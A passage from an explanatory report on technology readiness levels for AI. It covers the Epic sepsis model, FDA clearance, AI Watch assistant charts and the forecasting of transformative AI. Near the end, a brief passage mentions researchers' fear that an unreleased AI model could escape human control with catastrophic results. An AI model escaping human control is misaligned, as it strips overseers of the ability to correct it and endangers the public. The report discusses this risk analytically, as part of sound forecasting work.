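The model's misses were also hard to see. Nurses notice a false alarm immediately, but when the model misses a patient, nothing appears on the screen, a doctor eventually recognises the sepsis anyway, and no one records a software failure. Even years of use in hundreds of hospitals will not reveal the miss rate unless someone goes back through the records and counts, as the Michigan researchers did. An aircraft crash is obvious, which may be why the original scale could treat successful operation as proof.

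Lim and Daruwalla (2026) argue in *Technology readiness is not clinical translation readiness* that technical maturity is the wrong test for health technology, and they propose separate levels for adoption, implementation and benefit to patients. The sepsis model supports their argument, but the model's strongest point was adoption, so a scale that gives credit for adoption needs to keep it clearly separate from benefit.

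### Whether regulatory clearance solves the problem

Epic's original model had no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but the FDA stated in guidance in September 2022 that software that raises an alarm for sepsis counts as a device. In April 2024, the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI sepsis test made by Prenosis.

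Clearance would have helped, because a company has to state what its product is for and show the regulator test results before selling it. Some readiness scales give clearance a lot of weight. The unified AIRL caps uncertified systems at level 7, which would have kept the sepsis model off the top two levels. Souei and colleagues assign level 9 to any system that has either regulatory clearance or adoption at several centres. Under that rule, the sepsis model qualifies through adoption alone, and a cleared product qualifies even if no hospital has bought it.

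But clearance comes before most of the evidence that level 9 is supposed to represent. Berkhout and colleagues cite a 2024 review of FDA-approved AI devices, which found that only 9% included a prospective study for monitoring after release and fewer than 2% came with detailed scientific publications on safety and efficacy. A regulator that had approved the sepsis model on data from 2013 to 2015 would not have known about the 2020 surge in alerts unless someone had been required to report it.

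Clearance also applies to a product as a whole, even though its accuracy depends on the hospital. This matters more since the overhaul, because each customer trains the model on its own patients. The versions therefore differ slightly, and a good result in Cleveland is only weak evidence about the version in Michigan. Before showing alerts to nurses, a hospital can test its own version by running it silently for a few months, at level 6 on the clinical scale, and counting the cases it misses.

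## Whether readiness levels informed AGI forecasts

Readiness levels seem to have had almost no direct influence on AGI forecasts. A search in December 2026 found no AGI forecast that uses a TRL, an MLTRL level or any other readiness level as an input. The search did not cover every work that cites the main papers, so a forecast could mention them in passing. Most of the links it found go the other way, from research on transformative AI to the AI Watch reports.

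Of the groups that adapted the scale, only the AI Watch team set out to use it for forecasting. In the journal version of their method, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues named the "depth, breadth and timelines" of AI's effect on society as the main unanswered questions. They aimed to forecast some short-term and mid-term trends but did not try to predict when AGI would arrive.

### Virtual assistants in 2000, 2010 and 2020

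Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the virtual assistant as their worked example. This is a program such as Siri or Alexa that answers questions and carries out small tasks. In the 2022 edition of their report, they gave assistants three levels of generality. The last column is again an interpretation, not an AI Watch rating.

| Generality level | What the assistant does | TRL in the 2022 edition | Late 2026 (interpretation) |
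|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set written queries in one domain | Spots keywords and gives stock answers, for example when selling tickets | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Spoken queries in many domains | Accepts unrestricted speech or text and composes its own answers | 7–9 | 9 |
| 3. Fully open-ended | Discusses any topic, learns the user's routines and acts before anyone asks | 1–3 | 9 for acting unprompted, otherwise undecided |

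Most AI Watch charts show a technology at a single point in time. For assistants, the team also drew curves for 2000 and 2010, and nearly all the change is at level 2. Around 2000, level 2 was at TRL 1 to 3. Personal computers could recognise speech, and IBM had launched a phone with email and a calendar in 1994, but its owners had to use menus instead of speech. By 2010 the range was TRL 3 to 7. Google had introduced voice search in 2002, and IBM was testing Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Siri, Google Now, Cortana and the Amazon Echo then raised level 2 to TRL 7 to 9 by 2020.

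The ratings for past years are rough. Some research projects from the 1980s and early 1990s could answer typed questions about Unix or tourism. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote that these were successfully demonstrated in "relevant scenarios" and gave them TRL 7, but their own rubric puts a relevant environment at only TRL 6. The range for 2020 is too cautious. Millions of people already owned assistants that answered spoken questions, which is TRL 9. The team went as low as TRL 7 because assistants could not yet make decisions and fully support their users, as advertising implied they could, but that objection is more about level 3.

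From the three curves, the team inferred that the steep drop in readiness had moved from after level 1 in 2000 to after level 2 in 2020. Researchers had begun working on level 3 only once level 2 was nearly ready. The team thought level 3 "may be changing rapidly to higher TRLs", because companies were investing heavily and level 2 assistants were widespread. It added that a very general assistant on every device could bring a major transformation in the coming years.

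The team also made a good argument for comparing whole curves. Phones kept taking on new tasks even after nearly everyone had a smartphone. A chart with a generality axis can show this progress, which someone tracking only the share of people with a smartphone would miss.

### Assistants in 2026

The team was right about the direction. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about six months after the second edition. By September 2026 the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). That figure covers everything from homework questions to programming, so it is evidence for level 2 but little indication of how many people use an assistant that acts unprompted.

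Products with that ability exist. Since September 2025, a ChatGPT feature called Pulse has prepared a morning briefing from a user's earlier chats without being asked. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", assistants that stay on all day. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) explains in *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* that each dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working when its user is away. 赛博禅心 (2026) reported in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* that subscribers to two paid plans could use dots from the first day.

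In one of 爱范儿's examples, a rival releases a competing product in the evening. The user phones the dot, asks it to rework a product launch, and receives new plans the next morning. The user still has to notice the problem and give the order, so the example is better evidence that the dot can work unattended than that it can anticipate what the user needs. Pulse is the stronger case for TRL 9, although its briefings are a narrow form of initiative.

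The rest of level 3 is harder to rate. An assistant must also hold professional conversations on any topic and understand irony, emotion and meaningful pauses. Current assistants can do much of this, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did not specify a test for whether an assistant does enough of it to qualify.

### Why the chart gives no dates

Suppose that someone in 2020 had used the chart to estimate when level 3 would reach TRL 9. Level 2 had moved from TRL 1–3 to TRL 7–9 in twenty years, a gain of between four and eight levels, or 0.2 to 0.4 levels a year. Level 3 was at TRL 1–3 and so had six to eight levels to go:

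- fastest case: 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 years, so 2035
- slowest case: 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 years, so 2060

A level 3 feature was on sale in 2025. The AI Watch team never calculated a forecast date from TRLs, and was right not to, because TRLs are not equal steps with a standard duration. A technology can stay at TRL 3 for decades and then pass through the next six levels in a couple of years.

The chart also leaves out the causes of progress. Speech recognition and search held back level 2, while level 3 needed large language models, so how long level 2 took does not indicate how long level 3 would take. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues credited computing power, data and neural networks with much of the advance at level 2, but neither axis shows them. They warned that a financial crisis, a pandemic or a loss of investment could end a trend, but did not consider that it could speed up as sharply as it did.

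The 2022 edition does forecast a timeframe for drones that touch the structures they inspect or do simple maintenance on them. Prototypes had measured the condition of industrial equipment with ultrasound and removed ice from wind turbines, so the team rated these drones TRL 7 and expected them to reach TRL 9 in "three to five years", or about 2025 to 2027. The forecast looks good, since companies including Voliro and Flyability now offer drones that hold an ultrasonic probe against a wall or tank.

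But the team must have based the drones' date on what it knew about those particular drones and their makers, not on the TRL. The same edition also puts ground robots that inspect sites by themselves at TRL 7 and calls their navigation close to market, yet gives no date for them. If TRL 7 implied a waiting time, the robots would have had a date too.

### What AI Watch took from forecasting research

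Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took their idea of transformation from Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies AI forecasting. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which he wrote with Jess Whittlestone, divides transformative AI into three levels. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, such as warfare or education, in a way that is practically irreversible. The middle level, called transformative AI, is comparable to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Radically transformative AI is comparable to farming or the steam engine, the technologies behind the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many other writers call this last level simply "transformative AI".

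The AI Watch team used the radical level to explain the top right corner of its charts. It mentioned the "broadly capable system" from Gruetzemacher's expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), as one example of AI that might belong there. That survey defined transformative AI, without using readiness levels, as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. It asked experts when AI would be able to do given shares of human tasks.

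Gruetzemacher also sat on the panel that checked the ratings. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues listed Gruetzemacher's field in 2020 as "AI progress & transformative AI". A forecaster of transformative AI therefore knew the method well and could easily have introduced readiness levels to AGI forecasting, but this doesn't appear to have happened.

The concept of radically transformative AI did carry over into Gruetzemacher's later work on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players run governments and companies that compete to develop AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes radically transformative AI as the most advanced level on the game's technology tree, the set of inventions that players unlock in order. Both the game and the AI Watch charts took the concept from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone.

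The Future of Life Institute's grant to Hernández-Orallo provides a second link. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave its number as RFP2-152 in the 2021 journal article. It is very probably the $220,000 award that the institute describes in *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* (2023), which doesn't include a grant number. The project was to study AGI safety through measures of generality. One of its questions was whether researchers should think about an AI system's abilities growing broader, instead of an explosion in a single measure of performance.

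Hernández-Orallo led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*). The Future of Life Institute funded it through a grant round that it restricted to safe and beneficial AGI because it thought most other funders were concentrating on shorter-term problems (*2018 international ai safety grants competition*).

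The grant makes it likely that thinking about AGI helped shape the generality axis, but that doesn't make the article an AGI forecast. The European Union and the Spanish and Valencian governments also funded the article.

### Where the readiness scales went next

Researchers who build or use readiness scales cite the AI Watch and MLTRL papers. Vasquez and colleagues, for instance, cite both as forerunners of their own scale. They use the papers to argue about how to rate a project, and they make no forecast. Medical reviews cite the papers for the same purpose.

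At least one source rates AGI directly. Envisioning's *artificial intelligence*, an entry in an online technology tracker, puts AGI at TRL 2 and AI in general at TRL 8. It gives no evidence for either rating and no date for AGI's arrival. TRL 2 means someone has formulated a concept, which has been true of AGI for decades, so the rating would have been just as defensible in 1990.

Hernández-Orallo wrote a chapter for the first volume of the OECD project that later produced the AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025. The indicators compare AI with people in nine areas, including language, vision and social interaction, on five-level scales. The levels describe how demanding a task AI can manage, and systems count even if they aren't in use.

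The University of Cambridge's page *Professor José Hernández-Orallo* also lists a 2026 *Nature* paper on general scales for evaluating AI, which he co-wrote with Martínez-Plumed. They rate each task by how much it demands of abilities such as reasoning or attention, and use an AI system's results to predict whether it will succeed at new tasks. The same scales apply to every task, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the AI Watch charts, where each technology has its own axis. However, the method doesn't predict the year in which a future system will succeed at a task.

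The scale that looks most like AI Watch's came from Google DeepMind, in Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). The DeepMind scale has one axis for performance and another for generality. A "competent" AGI, for example, would match at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The two groups have no authors in common, but Morris and colleagues compare their levels with the levels of driving automation, which AI Watch had also used, so the resemblance could come from that common model.

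The likeness to TRLs is also limited because Morris and colleagues rate performance, not readiness. One of their principles is to judge a system's potential rather than its deployment. A model that could do almost any office job in laboratory tests would meet their criteria even if nobody had ever installed it, but the same evidence would support only about TRL 4.

In the large surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, respondents to the question about human-level machine intelligence are told to think about feasibility, not adoption. The best-known AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus is when a company or research group will devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. The criteria include a long Turing test and the assembly of a model car, and all of them can be met in a laboratory.

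Models of AI timelines usually start from computing power or from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. One part of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, comes closer to readiness levels. Its forecasters first estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research engineering tasks. They then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as larger codebases and less frequent feedback. These gaps are much like those that separate TRL 4 from TRL 7, but the forecasters didn't use TRLs.

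### Whether AI can be transformative before TRL 9

The AI Watch team's boldest statement about the future is that a technology can't be transformative before it reaches TRL 9. The team argues that it must first become mainstream or reach critical parts of society, and that it can't do either until it is at TRL 9.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, whose concept this is, defined their levels by the *potential* for change, because nobody can be certain in advance what effect an AI system will have. A laboratory prototype could already count as transformative under their definition. The AI Watch claim is about actual change, which makes it easier to test but less useful as a warning.

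AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones, and they can start this work long before they release a product. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied this practice in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). On benchmarks, the company had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

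METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

These numbers are uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when models from other companies were included. The evidence also comes mainly from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

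Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that progress in the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The faster trend appears when unreleased models are included, so an assessor who waited for each model to reach the market would have noticed it late.

Whether this contradicts the AI Watch claim depends on what counts as TRL 9. If Anthropic's engineers rely on an unreleased model every day, the model is installed and working in a real setting, so it has arguably reached TRL 9 for that purpose. But Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also describe TRL 9 as full deployment on the market, which would put the model at a lower level. Under the first definition there is no contradiction, but AI can reach TRL 9 inside one company without the public knowing. Under the second there is a contradiction, because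 AI that nobody can buy is already having a large effect on AI development.

That effect hasn't yet transformed society. As METR understood it, AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. Some of the help also comes from models that Anthropic sells, which are at TRL 9 on either reading. The assessment therefore doesn't refute the claim, but it shows that the causes of a transformation can build up before the products that bring it to most people do.

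The argument is weakest where it assumes that technology changes society only when people adopt it. Nuclear weapons changed international politics after two had been used, without any market for them. Some researchers fear that an AI model could escape human control with catastrophic results. That model might be a test version its developer never meant to release, so it would reach critical parts of society without being a finished system that met its requirements.

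A model can cross Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research before it becomes a product, because the threshold depends on what AI does for its developer. A readiness scale that ends with deployment to customers can miss this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

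### Estimating the delay from demonstration to use

Readiness levels could still improve some forecasts. RAND's review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), documents significant limitations in the existing methods, so there is room for other kinds of evidence. TRLs are best suited to the period after a capability first appears, so they are of little use for forecasting when AI will be able to do half of all paid work. They are more useful for forecasting when AI will actually do half of it, as in Gruetzemacher's definition of transformative AI, because that forecast has to allow for the time between a demonstration and ordinary use.

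That time varies widely. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, a blind man, rode alone in one of Google's self-driving cars on public roads in Austin, a demonstration at roughly TRL 7. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, opened its driverless service in Phoenix five years later. OpenAI demonstrated a version of GPT-4 that could interpret pictures in March 2023 and began offering the feature to ChatGPT users six months later.

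With enough cases like these, a forecaster could estimate how long each kind of technology takes to get from TRL 4 or 7 to TRL 9. Software, machines and regulated products would probably need separate estimates. The forecaster would then combine the delays with a forecast of the demonstration itself:

P(in use by year *Y*) = Σ P(demonstrated in year *t*) × P(delay ≤ *Y* − *t*)

The numbers in the table are invented. They concern whether a program that can do a small company's accounts without supervision will be in use by 2030.

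| Year of demonstration | Chance of demonstration that year | Years left until 2030 | Chance that the delay is short enough | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 3 | 75% | 22.5% |
| 2028 | 30% | 2 | 60% | 18% |
| 2029 | 20% | 1 | 40% | 8% |
| Total | 80% | | | 48.5% |

The chance of a demonstration by 2029 is 80%, but the chance that the program is in use by 2030 is just under half. A headline about the 80% figure could easily mislead a government planning for the program's use. The TRL scale gives demonstration and use fixed definitions, so that everyone measures the same delay between them. The forecast would also have to specify the generality level, since a program that handles only simple accounts will be ready sooner.

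A technology can also reach TRL 9 without being widely used, because one successful deployment is enough. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that "technological readiness does not mean technological success", for reasons that include high costs, privacy concerns and products that people dislike, such as Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office that put users off assistants. A forecast of economic effects therefore also needs an estimate of the time between first deployment and wide adoption, which the TRL scale does not cover.

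Research on adoption could supply some of the evidence a forecaster would need. For *Technology readiness and the organizational journey towards AI adoption*, researchers asked AI experts in research, development and business to relate their experience to TRLs. The study suggests that people in companies can use the levels to describe how AI reaches them. However, it is qualitative, and a forecaster would need dates from many projects, including failed ones. Data from successful projects alone would make the delays between levels look too short, because it would leave out technologies that never got past, for example, TRL 4.

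Even good records of past delays might mislead a forecaster of AGI, because they would come from a time when people did the work of turning a prototype into a product. AI already writes much of the software that connects a model to other systems, and an AGI could by definition do nearly all of the work, so the delay between prototype and product might be much shorter. Clinical trials, safety certification and factory construction would still take time, and a forecaster would do better to estimate those steps separately than to apply one average past delay.
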